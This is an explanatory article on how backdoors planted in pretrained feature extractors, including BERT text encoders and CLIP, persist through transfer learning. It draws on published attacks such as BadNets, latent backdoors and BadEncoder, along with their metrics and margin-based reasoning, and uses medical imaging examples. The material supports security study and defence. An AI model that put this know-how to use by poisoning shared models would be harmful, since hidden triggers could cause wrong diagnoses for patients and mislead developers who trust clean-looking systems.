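# Why a backdoor in a pretrained feature extractor can survive transfer learning

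## Pretrained extractors, transfer learning and backdoors

Transfer learning reuses a model trained for one task as the starting point for another. It is the usual way to build an image classifier when labelled examples are scarce. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. A network trained on a million photographs learns weights that respond to edges, textures and shapes, and much of this is useful for very different pictures. So a developer downloads such a network, keeps most of it, and trains the rest on a smaller set of their own images.

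Transfer learning reuses a pretrained model's feature extractor, or encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features. A second and usually much smaller part, the classifier head, turns the features into a prediction.

Developers seldom know much about how someone else made the extractor, which creates a security risk. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the extractor has one, the new system can fail in a way that an attacker chose, even if every image and label the developer trained on was correct.

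### One system, two parts

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, write the extractor as a function f and the classifier head as a function g. The extractor maps an input x, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, to a list of features, f(x). The head assigns that list to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "benign mole" or "malignant", so the whole system is g(f(x)). Because g receives only the features, two images with the same features get the same answer for any choice of g, however different they look.

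Skin lesion classification is a good running example because people do build these classifiers from pretrained models. SwinV2-Base is a general image model whose public weights come from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. *ADAPT* (Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu, 2026) uses it as a baseline for several dermatology tasks. One task is to sort close-up images of lesions into seven classes, including melanoma and the common mole, with about ten thousand labelled images to learn from. Here, naming the object in a photograph is the source task and sorting lesions is the downstream task.

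The old head's outputs stand for everyday objects, so the developer replaces it with a new seven-output head, trained on the labelled lesions. The developer keeps the extractor but must still decide whether training may alter it.

### Freezing the extractor or retraining it

In frozen-feature transfer, the developer trains only the head g and leaves the extractor f unchanged. In full fine-tuning, the developer trains f and g together, starting from the downloaded weights of f. Both methods adjust weights to make the predictions g(f(x)) match the correct labels on the developer's examples.

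Training only the head changes far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods when adapting a pretrained model to judge whether lung nodules were malignant. Training the head alone adjusted 131,329 weights, under 0.3% of the 46,286,401 adjusted by full fine-tuning. It also performed much worse, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.595 compared with 0.900, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

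The gap between frozen and fully fine-tuned models is narrower for skin lesions. Sağlam and colleagues score their classifiers by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights rare and common diagnoses equally. SwinV2-Base averaged 0.562 across two sets of lesion images when frozen and 0.660 when fully fine-tuned.

Freezing the extractor saves time (26 minutes against 73 in the lung experiment). It also limits overfitting, since a network with tens of millions of weights free to change may fit chance patterns in a small data set. Phuntsho and colleagues cite evidence that full fine-tuning sometimes does worse than training the head alone when the pretrained features are already informative. Partial fine-tuning is a compromise in which the developer updates the later layers, which tend to hold more specialised features, and freezes the earlier ones. The head need not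 be a neural layer. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection*, Schmitz, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) passed the features to a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new image the label of the stored examples whose features are closest to its own.

Freezing the extractor preserves everything it learned, including any backdoor, whereas full fine-tuning on the developer's clean data may overwrite the backdoor.

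### How common reuse is

Reusing pretrained models is close to the default in medical imaging. Schmitz and colleagues reviewed 27 recent studies of skin lesion analysis and marked 24 of them as using fine-tuning or transfer learning. The sample is small, and their search covered only work built mainly on convolutional networks, a family of image models for which pretrained weights are easy to find, so this proportion is not a reliable estimate for machine learning as a whole.

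Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public model repository, reported that its site had more than two million public models and that the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reported that later that year the site listed 151,448 models derived from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen. These figures don't count reused image extractors, because Qwen is best known for language models and "derived" covers compressed copies as well as retrained ones, but they do show how much can depend on a few popular originals. When Ji and colleagues searched the machine learning projects active on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2016, they found one of five popular pretrained image networks in 13.7% of them.

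Models are also reused in chains, each derived from the one before. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants in a tree of five generations. A developer who downloads a model from the bottom of such a tree is trusting whoever made each of its ancestors, probably without knowing who they are.

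### What the attacker controls

A backdoor needs a trigger and, in most work on this subject, a target class, which is the wrong answer the attacker wants the finished system to give. In the skin example, the target class might be "benign".

"Trigger" can mean two different things. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) study a single pattern δ that the attacker can add to any clean image x, producing x + δ, and that is meant to work on all images. For Ji and colleagues, the trigger is one particular input, such as a photograph of the attacker's own face, which the system should take for someone else's. Their attacker can't control what reaches the system, and a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, so they also count close variants of that input, such as blurred or noisy copies. A pattern endangers every image the attacker can alter, while a single-input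 trigger endangers only that input and its close variants, which also makes it very hard to find by accident.

A poisoned extractor is one that carries a backdoor, whether the attacker put it there through the extractor's training data or by changing its weights directly. This is a different threat from poisoned downstream data, in which the attacker tampers with the data used to train the new classifier. For example, an attacker might slip doctored photographs into a hospital's training set, each with a small mark in the corner and the label "benign", so that the classifier learns that the mark means "benign". A careful audit of the hospital's data might find these photographs. If the backdoor came with a downloaded extractor and the hospital's photographs and labels are all genuine, auditing them will not reveal it.

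The threat model, meaning the assumptions about who can do what, divides the work at the moment of release:

| | Attacker | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor as released | controls it | accepts it as it comes |
| Downstream images and labels | cannot touch them | supplies them, all clean |
| The new classifier head | cannot touch it | chooses and trains it |
| Freezing or fine-tuning | cannot influence it | decides |

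The attacker has to finish before the head g exists, so they cannot adjust g to suit the backdoor. They can influence g only through the features that f produces.

Ji and colleagues point out that a tampered extractor can enter a system while the developer is building it, or later, as an update to a component already in use. It can also be part of a larger pretrained model, where the developer may not think to look for it.

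Studies differ on how much the attacker knows, which affects how serious the threat is. The attacker in Ji and colleagues does not know the head, the tuning method or the downstream data, and for a targeted attack starts from the trigger input and one reference example of the target class. The attacker in Jin and colleagues knows more. This attacker has no access to the downstream data or the training, but can guess the type of task and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect a small set of similar images, such as public chest X-rays if the expected task is detecting pneumonia. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the backdoor carries over to arbitrary unrelated tasks. This limits the attack, though perhaps only mildly for an extractor that many people will put to predictable medical uses.

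### How to count a successful attack

A backdoor that made the system misclassify ordinary images would soon be noticed, so studies report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary images that the system classifies correctly, along with a measure of how well the attack works, usually the attack success rate. Jin and colleagues compute this rate by adding the trigger to every test image and taking the share that the system then puts in the target class.

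Some of those images already belonged to the target class. A system without a backdoor would also assign them to that class, so counting them as successes overstates how well the attack works.

The effect is very large with two classes. In one test, Jin and colleagues compare attacks on a system that labels microscope images of lymph node tissue "tumor" or "no tumor". The target class is "no tumor", which is the dangerous direction because a missed tumor delays treatment. They applied an older attack, Latent Backdoor (2019), to ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and then fine-tuned the whole network on clean tissue images from other hospitals. The attack success rate was 57.02%, so the attack appears to work more often than it fails.

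They also report a stricter figure, the flip rate, which is the share of images from outside the target class that the system puts in that class only when the trigger is present. By that measure, the same attack scored 1.89%.

Made-up numbers show how both figures can be right. Take 1,000 test images, half with tumours and half without, and a classifier that is correct on 83% of them, about the clean accuracy in the experiment:

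| True class | Images | Labelled "no tumor", no trigger | Labelled "no tumor", with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | 500 | 445 | 445 |
| Tumour | 500 | 115 | 124 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 569 |

With the trigger, the classifier answered "no tumor" on 569 of 1,000 images, an attack success rate of 56.9%. But it gave that answer 560 times without the trigger. The trigger changed only nine diagnoses, a flip rate of 1.8% across the 500 tumour images. Nearly all of the apparent success comes from healthy tissue labelled correctly and tumours that the classifier missed even without the trigger.

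The distortion shrinks as the number of classes grows, because each class holds a smaller share of the images. When Jin and colleagues tried the same older attack on aerial photographs, with "parking lot" as one of many classes, the two rates were 5.43% and 0.14%. An attack that works keeps most of its score under either rule. The strongest one in the tumour test fell from 91.94% to 71.81%.

The flip rate, by contrast, can understate an attack's success when the classifier is mediocre. It divides by all the images outside the target class, including those that the classifier already assigns to the target class without the trigger, which can never count as flips. In the made-up example, the classifier already gets 115 of the 500 tumours wrong in this way, so even a trigger that worked every time would score only 77%.

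Some attacks have no target class, so their success is measured as the share of triggered images that the system misclassifies. Jin and colleagues score one such attack, NeuBA, this way in the same tumour test and get 15.66%. This figure is not comparable with the 57.02% for Latent Backdoor, which measures how often triggered images are classified as the target class. It should also be compared with the error rate without a trigger. The classifier built on the NeuBA extractor had a clean accuracy of 84.39%, so it already misclassified 15.61% of the images without a trigger.

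## How the fault is held in the features instead of the labels

The simplest kind of backdoor is a rule about labels, such as "if there is a yellow square on the sign, answer 'speed limit'". For this rule to work, the extractor has to respond to the yellow square, and the head has to connect that response to the "speed limit" output. A developer who reuses the extractor discards the old head. The extractor may still respond to the yellow square, but the response no longer leads to any particular answer.

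In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) measured how much of a backdoor's effect survives transfer learning. They put a backdoor in a network for American traffic signs, which then misread more than 90% of the signs that carried the trigger sticker. Then, as an unsuspecting developer would, they kept the convolutional layers, which serve as the feature extractor, and trained new final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new classifier got 74.9% of ordinary signs right, but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A small part of that drop comes from the sticker itself, since accuracy also fell from 72.7% to 70.2% in a matching network with no backdoor.

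The tampering lowered accuracy on triggered signs by about eleven points, but the network still classified most of them correctly. Some neurons that had responded only to the trigger in the American network still did so in the Swedish one, so the extractor had kept its trigger detector but lost the target class. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Regula Sub-rosa* that transfer learning would completely disrupt a backdoor of this kind, which is right about the target class but a little too strong about the detector.

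Less of the backdoor remains if the developer lets the extractor change too. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a network for German traffic signs was trained further on Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while one that an attacker writes directly into the weights disappeared after one pass through the data.

### Two conditions on a poisoned extractor

For the target class to survive the loss of the old head, the fault has to be complete before any head is involved. Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024), in *Mudjacking*, describe an extractor of this kind by two properties. Write f for the extractor before anyone tampered with it and f′ for the poisoned version. Let x be any ordinary input, x + δ the same input with the trigger in place, and y an ordinary example of the target class. Then:

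- Convergence: f′(x + δ) ≈ f′(y). Triggered inputs land near the features of the target class.
- Preservation: f′(x) ≈ f(x). Ordinary inputs keep almost the features they had.

Neither condition involves a label or a head. In the skin lesion example, the extractor maps a photograph of a melanoma to melanoma features when the trigger is absent and to the features of a harmless mole when it is present. The developer then trains a new head on correct labels, and the head learns, as it should, to classify mole-like features as "benign". This training links those features to the target class, which the attacker could not do.

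*DeDe* (2024), which proposes a way to detect triggered images, adds a third equation for a clean extractor: f(x + δ) = f(x). The trigger doesn't change the features a clean extractor produces, so the fault needs both the poisoned weights and the trigger. These equalities are idealised, and in practice researchers measure how close two lists of features are, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

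Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, took 1,024 random images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and averaged the similarity between them:

| | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean extractor | 0.219 | 0.292 |
| Poisoned extractor | 0.244 | 0.990 |

The poisoned extractor gives triggered images of frogs, ships and trucks nearly the same features. This shows that triggered images cluster together, but not that the cluster belongs to the target class. The left-hand column is consistent with preservation but doesn't prove it, because the features of individual images could have changed while the average similarity stayed about the same.

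*Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) comes closer to showing both conditions at once, for an extractor that turns text prompts into features for an image generator. The clean and poisoned versions produced closely matching features for a thousand ordinary captions. Captions containing triggers formed separate clusters, and each cluster also contained the clean version's features for the attacker's chosen text. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of features with many more dimensions, and such plots can make groups look more separate than they are. *Patronus* (2025) reports that triggered inputs also cluster in backdoored language models, but not in clean ones.

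If the fault is in the features, retraining the head alone should not fix it. Liu and colleagues tested this on a ten-class image classifier built on a poisoned extractor. The classifier was right on 76.46% of ordinary images and 0.10% of triggered ones, and it put 99.82% of the triggered images from other classes in the target class. They then retrained the head on the clean training data plus one triggered image with its correct label. The attack success rate fell to 0.44%, but the head now put most triggered images in other wrong classes. Its accuracy on them rose only to 11.14%, about what guessing would give.

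Retraining the head on many correctly labeled images that carried the exact trigger brought accuracy on triggered images to 58.91%. A real developer could do this only after discovering the trigger. So the poisoned features keep some information about the original image, and a head trained on triggered images can use it. Repairing the extractor itself brought the figure to 73.38%, close to the accuracy on ordinary images.

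### Latent backdoors

In an early statement of the idea, Yao and colleagues proposed tying the trigger to "features rather than labels". They called the result a latent backdoor because it has no visible effect until someone builds the right classifier on top of the feature extractor. Unlike Ji and colleagues a year earlier, they wanted a trigger pattern that would work on any input.

The original network is called the teacher, and the developer's network is called the student. Each student trained on clean data, and training changed only its last layer or last two layers.

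| Task | Teacher recognises | Student recognises | Attack success | Clean accuracy, poisoned teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten 0 to 4 | Handwritten 5 to 9 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | German signs | American signs | 100.0% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | Celebrities | 65 other people | 100.0% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | Celebrities' faces | Irises of 520 people | 100.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

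Yao and colleagues count successes as Jin and colleagues do, but they added the trigger to images from outside the student model's own data. In the digit test, they used images of 0 to 4 on a student trained to recognize only 5 to 9. None of these images could belong to the target class, so correct classifications don't inflate the success rate. The test is odd because the student has no correct class for these images, but Yao and colleagues report the same success rate when they added the trigger to the student's own test images.

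The iris result is less surprising than it looks in the table. The teacher's public task was recognising faces, but the attacker knew the student would identify irises and had iris images from other people. Jin and colleagues' attacker has the same kind of advance knowledge about chest X-rays.

Yao and colleagues also tried pictures of the target from a different source than the student's training data. The attack success rate was 100% for American stop signs they photographed with phones, 99.8% for politicians' faces and 90.8% for volunteers' irises. The rate was lower when the attacker had only one picture of the target, and the attack depended on the developer leaving the affected layers frozen.

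*Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* concludes that the attack does not compromise the student's accuracy on clean inputs, and that a poisoned teacher is therefore as attractive as a clean one. The results support this on three of the four tasks, but on face recognition accuracy was 97.4% with the clean teacher and 91.8% with the poisoned one, so the error rate roughly tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. Accuracy was between 3.4 and 6.0 points lower than with a clean teacher in three versions of the face experiment, which differed in where the network held the fault and how much of the network stayed frozen. The slides for the conference talk of the same name mark the 5.6-point drop on the same page as the claim that there is no harm.

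For faces, the attack worked every time it was triggered, but it was not well hidden from a developer who compares teachers. Such a developer would pick the clean teacher, though probably without suspecting why the other was worse. A developer who downloads only the backdoored teacher and gets 91.8% accuracy has nothing to compare it with and may be satisfied.

### Extractors trained without labels

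Yao and colleagues' teacher models learned from labelled images, but many later extractors learn by self-supervised training, which needs no labels. In one common form, the network is trained to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same picture, perhaps cropped or blurred, and different features for different pictures. Such a network has no source-task classes, so a backdoor in it can't be tied to a source label.

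Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed that such extractors can still carry a targeted backdoor. They tested small extractors of their own and two large public ones, one from Google trained on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. For each, they kept the extractor frozen, trained a new head on clean data, and counted how many triggered test images were classified as the target class. The baseline in the table is the same measurement with a clean extractor.

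| Extractor trained on | Downstream task | Baseline | Attack success | Clean accuracy, clean extractor | Clean accuracy, poisoned extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR10 | House numbers | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| CIFAR10 | Objects (STL10) | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| ImageNet (Google) | Traffic signs | 5.47% | 98.93% | 76.53% | 78.42% |
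| ImageNet (Google) | House numbers | 32.28% | 99.93% | 72.55% | 73.77% |
| ImageNet (Google) | Objects (STL10) | 10.24% | 99.99% | 95.66% | 95.68% |
| Image–text pairs (CLIP) | Traffic signs | 5.37% | 99.33% | 82.36% | 82.14% |
| Image–text pairs (CLIP) | House numbers | 20.79% | 99.99% | 70.60% | 70.27% |
| Image–text pairs (CLIP) | Objects (STL10) | 10.00% | 99.81% | 97.09% | 96.69% |

The baseline is high for house numbers because the target, the digit one, is the most common class in that collection. Jia and colleagues' success rate includes test images that already belonged to the target class. The same practice made a weak attack look strong in the tumour test, but it makes little difference here. When Liu and colleagues measured BadEncoder again without those images, the rate stayed between 97.07% and 100% across six combinations of extractor and task. Gong worked on both papers,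 so this is not an independent check, but Feng and colleagues also got 100% on house numbers with their own poisoned extractor.

To explain the attack's success, Jia and colleagues compared the features of triggered test images with those of a reference image, an ordinary picture of the target class. The cosine similarities were much higher for the poisoned extractor than for the clean one. This result bears more directly on convergence than Feng and colleagues' 0.990, which comes from comparing triggered images with one another, but Jia and colleagues plot it as a curve instead of giving a single number.

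CLIP allows a further test, because it can classify images without a trained head. It computes features for a short description of each class, such as "A photo of a truck", and picks the description whose features are most similar to the image's. Jia and colleagues poisoned only the image encoder, and the attack success rate was still at least 99.82% on all three tasks. Nobody had trained a head on the poisoned features, so the fault can't have come from that training.

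Jia and colleagues say that clean accuracy mostly stayed within one point, but on house numbers, with the extractor trained on CIFAR10, it rose from 58.50% to 69.32%. They suspect that the tampering improved the features for these cluttered pictures. If so, the attack did not preserve the features of ordinary inputs, but a developer would have no reason to complain about the higher accuracy. By contrast, when CLIP was used without a trained head, accuracy on the object task fell from 94.60% to 92.80%. The text features stay fixed in that setting, so no new head can adjust to a shift in the image features.

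Jia and colleagues also tried Yao and colleagues' attack on the same kind of extractor, where its highest success rate was 24.16%, against about 99% for BadEncoder. They gave the older attack only one picture of the target class, whereas Yao and colleagues had used between 3 and 50 in their main tests. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much information each attack needs than of which would work better with ample data.

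BadEncoder remains a standard test case for defences. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) uses a version with a head trained on clean images of house numbers. However, BadEncoder's success depends on the extractor staying frozen. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists both BadEncoder and Yao and colleagues' attack as not durable under full fine-tuning.

### When the new task lacks the target class

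A classifier head can output only the classes it has. If a poisoned extractor gives triggered images the features of the digit one, a house-number classifier will label them "one", but a traffic-sign classifier has no class for that digit. Feng and colleagues built three classifiers on one poisoned extractor with this target. The attack success rate was 100% for house numbers. They give no rate for traffic signs or everyday objects because those classifiers had no target class.

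The attack depends on whether the new head has learned to give some answer to features in that region, whatever the class is called. The attacker has never seen the developer's images and has to assume that other pictures of the same thing get similar features, which is often reasonable. Wang and colleagues plotted the features that an ordinary image network gave to dog pictures from the internet and to the dogs in CIFAR10, and both sets fell in the same region.

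The attack can also fail. Jia and colleagues made three poisoned extractors, each with a different picture of a truck as the reference for the target class, and trained a head on each. The attack success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. In the two failures, the new classifier did not recognise the reference picture as a truck. The 0.23% rate is far below the 10.38% that a clean extractor gives, which suggests that the trigger was still moving images to one place in the features, but to a place that the head had learned to assign to another class. "Truck" was among the classes in all three cases. The attack therefore also needs triggered images to converge on features that the new head assigns to the target class, and only the developer's training determines which features those are.

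If the downstream task doesn't include the target class, triggered images still get the wrong features, and the head still assigns them a label. A chest X-ray with the features of a skin mole would get whichever diagnosis the head assigns to that region of feature space. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes this situation in language models, for triggers tied to a fixed list of features rather than to a class. The attacker no longer controls the label and can't know it in advance, because the downstream data, the random starting weights and the course of training all affect the new head's decision boundaries. The label may even be correct for some inputs, but the system is still unsafe when the trigger is present.

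Ordinary testing would not reveal any of this. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers for everyday objects on an extractor with a backdoor targeting traffic signs. Accuracy on clean inputs was 75.94%, compared with 76.14% for a clean extractor. An attacker can also target several tasks at once. One extractor in the study had separate backdoors for traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects, each with its own trigger, and the attacks had success rates of 93.35%, 100% and 100%, respectively.

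The target class may also be added later. Yao and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that does not recognise Elon Musk but contains a latent backdoor targeting him. If Tesla builds its own system from that model and adds genuine, correctly labelled photographs of Musk, the backdoor becomes active because the trigger now has a target class.

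## How a new classifier inherits the fault

A classifier head receives only the extractor's features, so if a poisoned extractor gave a triggered photograph of a melanoma exactly the same features as a photograph of an ordinary mole, any head would classify the two the same way. Real poisoned extractors make the features similar but not identical, so whether a head classifies both photographs the same way depends on how far apart their features are and how close they are to the boundary between two classes.

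### How close is close enough

How the fault carries over is easiest to work out for a linear head, which is a single layer. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score. It picks the class with the highest score.

Take the target class and one rival. Let w be the list of differences between their weights, and c the difference between their constants. For a list of features v, the target class leads the rival by a margin of

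m(v) = w · v + c

where w · v means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Now let v be the features of an ordinary example of the target class that the head classifies correctly, and u the features of a triggered input. The margin at u is

m(u) = m(v) + w · (u − v) ≥ m(v) − ‖w‖ × ‖u − v‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length (norm) of w, and ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two lists of features. The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which w · (u − v) is at most ‖w‖ × ‖u − v‖ in size. So the head will put the triggered input in the target class if m(v) is greater than ‖w‖ × ‖u − v‖ for every rival class.

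Suppose the margin is 3 and the norm is 2. If the triggered features lie 0.5 away from the ordinary ones, the margin can shrink by at most 1, so the target class still wins by at least 2. At a distance of 2, the margin can shrink by as much as 4, and the rival may win by 1. This worst case arises only if the features have moved straight towards the rival. A move of the same size parallel to the boundary would leave the margin at 3.

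The threshold distance in this example is 1.5, the margin divided by the norm. This is also the distance from v to the boundary between the two classes, so the condition is that the triggered features are closer to the ordinary example than the boundary is. Doubling all the head's weights would double both the margin and the norm, so the threshold would stay the same.

Cosine similarity, the usual measure in this field, can overstate how close features are for this purpose. Two feature vectors of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 1.4 apart, just inside the limit in the example. At 0.98 they are 2 apart, which exceeds the limit, so the guarantee no longer holds.

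A similar bound covers the nearest-neighbour rule. If the nearest stored example of the target class is a distance r from v and the nearest example of any other class is a distance R from v, the rule assigns the triggered input to the target class whenever ‖u − v‖ is less than (R − r)/2. Heads with several layers also have a bound, but it is usually looser because each layer can stretch distances. No such bound exists for a random forest, because its many decision trees compare single features with thresholds, and a tiny change can cross a threshold.

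This argument assumes that the head classifies the ordinary example correctly. A head that has learned the target class well tends to place that class's examples far from any decision boundary, so careful training on clean data can make the attack more reliable. The argument also assumes that the extractor stays as the attacker left it.

### Four systems built on poisoned extractors

Ji and colleagues tested whether faults carry over to heads the attacker had never seen. They built four systems, for skin lesions, spoken digits, faces and car steering, and used particular inputs as triggers.

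In each trial, the researchers chose a test input that a system with a clean extractor classified correctly and used it as the trigger. They picked another input at random as the reference example, and its class became the target. They then built a complete system on an extractor poisoned for that pair and tested it on the trigger. Each set of experiments used 100 different triggers, so a success rate of 98% means that the attack worked for 98 of them. In the studies of trigger patterns, the rate is instead the share of images carrying one pattern on which the attack works. A system with a clean extractor classified every trigger correctly, so each success means the poisoned extractor changed the answer, as with the flip rate.

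| System | Downstream data | Accuracy, clean extractor | Accuracy lost with poisoned extractor | Attack success | Mean confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 3,239 images, 3 types of disease | 77.2% | 0.3 points | 98% | 0.865 |
| Spoken digits | 4,684 recordings | 82.2% | 0.6 points | 96% | 0.943 |
| Faces | 25,000 pictures of 500 people | 90.2% | 0.3 points | 97% | 0.903 |

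With 100 trials, the differences between these success rates could easily be due to chance. Confidence is the probability that the system assigns to the target class. Ji and colleagues also made ten close variants of each trigger. For the triggers that worked, the variants worked every time. The poisoned extractors lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy on the source tasks.

These are the best of several versions of the attack. Less successful versions worked on 76% of skin lesion triggers and 67% of faces. An attacker who can't see the finished system can't test which version works best on it, but the same version did best on all three tasks, so reporting only the best version probably doesn't overstate the attack's success much. A more serious limitation is that the reference examples came from the same collections as the developer's training data, although the developer did not train on those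 particular examples. The margin argument depends on the head recognising the reference picture, which is more likely when the picture comes from a familiar collection.

One extractor can hold several such faults. In the skin lesion system, Ji and colleagues tested extractors with ten triggers each and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier assigned all ten inputs to their target classes. This happened 90% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary lesions fell by 1.2 points.

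The main results don't test the simple argument directly, because the developer in these experiments retrained the extractor along with the head. The features could have drifted apart during that training, but mostly they didn't drift far enough to stop the attack. Ji and colleagues report the frozen case only for speech, where all 100 attacks worked and mean confidence rose from 0.943 to 0.962. Freezing also lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 12 points, so the researchers judged it a poor option and kept to full fine-tuning.

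The steering system combines images from three cameras, each with its own extractor, and its head predicts a steering wheel angle instead of a class. Ji and colleagues therefore measured the squared error of the predicted angle instead of a success rate. The error averaged 0.018 with a clean extractor and at least ten times that on the trigger scenes with poisoned extractors, ranging from 0.18 to 0.26 depending on which networks they combined. In one arrangement, the trigger was the centre camera's image, but the poisoned extractors processed only the left and right images. The error was still 0.18, perhaps because all three cameras show much the same road.

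This shows that a fault in one extractor can pass through a head that mixes that extractor's features with those of clean ones. The measure counts any large error, so it can't establish whether the attacker can choose the angle. The attack was also less well hidden here, since the error on ordinary scenes rose by 0.0035, or about a fifth, in the default arrangement.

### Changing the head

The default head in these experiments was a single layer. Ji and colleagues also tried three larger heads on the skin lesion and speech systems. The first had two ordinary layers. The second added a convolutional layer before the single layer, and the third instead added a residual block, which is a small group of layers with a shortcut around it.

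| Head | Skin lesions | Spoken digits |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 98% | 96% |
| Two layers | 99% | 94% |
| Residual block and one layer | 94% | 94% |
| Convolutional layer and one layer | 80% | 91% |
| Share of extractors that worked with every head | 73% | 78% |

In the table, most poisoned extractors worked with any given head, but about a quarter failed with at least one. This supports a weaker claim than Ji and colleagues' conclusion that the attack does not depend on the head.

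The failures seem to have been largely independent. If each head failed on a random selection of extractors, about 74% of the skin lesion extractors would work with all three larger heads (0.99 × 0.94 × 0.80), almost exactly what Ji and colleagues found. So there was probably no group of bad extractors that failed with every head. This is consistent with the margin argument for triggers whose features land near a boundary, because each newly trained head puts its boundaries in slightly different places. Retraining the whole network also adds some randomness, so two runs with the same head might have disagreed too.

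To explain why the choice of head matters so little, Ji and colleagues call common heads "pseudo-linear". The poisoned extractor shifts the trigger's features away from those of its true class and towards those of the target class. If the head's output moves in proportion to this shift, the fault in the features becomes a fault in the answer. They write the condition as

Δ(g∘f) ∝ Δ(f)

where Δ(f) is the shift in the features, Δ(g∘f) is the resulting shift in the output of the whole system, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Heads are usually small, often a single layer, and small heads tend to behave this way.

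This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Ji and colleagues did not measure whether the two shifts were proportional in their systems. Proportionality also doesn't guarantee that the attack works, because a proportional response can still be too small, relative to the margin, to move the input across a boundary. Finally, they present the condition as sufficient, but an attack can work without it, because any head, however irregular, gives the same output for two inputs with identical features.

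*TrojanZoo* (2020), a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, repeats the pseudo-linear explanation. It also measures how often five attacks send triggered images to the target class with five kinds of head: two made of neural layers, a Bayes classifier, a support vector machine and a random forest. Both the source and the downstream task use CIFAR10.

Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, which puts the fault in the features, scored between 99.8% and 100% with every head. The lowest score came from the random forest, which uses threshold tests rather than a linear function. A BadNets backdoor, which ties the trigger to a label, scored 72.4% with a single layer and 64.7% with the support vector machine. An attack that uses reflections as triggers fell further, from 79.2% to 61.5%. Only the strongest attacks fit *TrojanZoo*'s description of attack performance as seemingly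 independent of the head. The closer the triggered features are to those of the target class, the less the choice of head can affect the attack's success.

Ji and colleagues doubt that a developer could protect the system with a more complicated head. Such heads need more computing power and are hard to train on the small data sets typical of transfer learning, and the true relation between features and classes may be nearly linear. The convolutional head lowered the attack's success rate on skin lesions, but only to 80%.

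### When the trigger carries over without its target

In the traffic-sign test in *BadNets*, the Swedish classifier inherited a response to the sticker but no target class. The test is limited evidence about whether target classes transfer, because the American network that the researchers examined before and after transfer gave triggered signs a random wrong label, so it had no single target class to pass on.

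The damage also varied by type of sign. The sticker lowered accuracy on mandatory signs by 22.3 points in the poisoned system and by 4.8 points in a matching clean system. On prohibitory signs, the losses were 8.3 and 4.3 points. On warning signs, the poisoned system lost 22.6 points, but the backdoor did not cause most of this loss, since the clean system lost 17.3 points.

A simple model fits these results. Suppose the trigger adds the same vector d to the features of every image, so that f′(x + δ) = f′(x) + d. With a linear head, the trigger then changes each class's score by a fixed amount, whatever the image shows. If d is small, only images near a decision boundary change class, but if it is large enough, all triggered images go to the class whose score it raises most.

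In *BadNets*, the Swedish system did worse on triggered signs when the American network responded more strongly to the trigger. With one version of the network, the system scored 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on signs without it, a gap close to the 25% drop that the abstract reports. With the strongest version, it scored 30.8% and 59.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary signs was then more than 13 points below that of a clean system, so a developer would have had good reason to reject it.

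Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) observed the second half of the prediction in language models. In *The Ripple Effect*, they took text encoders with backdoors, froze them, and trained new heads on clean data for unrelated tasks. In one test, a backdoored version of BERT, a widely used encoder, had learned to treat any film review containing a trigger word as negative. The new task was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, films and plants. The system put 6.09% of the entries under "animal" without the trigger and 99.88% with it.

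Nobody chose "animal", and an attacker might not want this result, because a system that puts every text containing a certain word in one category is likely to attract attention. Zhang and colleagues call such effects "backdoor complications" and treat them as a weakness of the attack.

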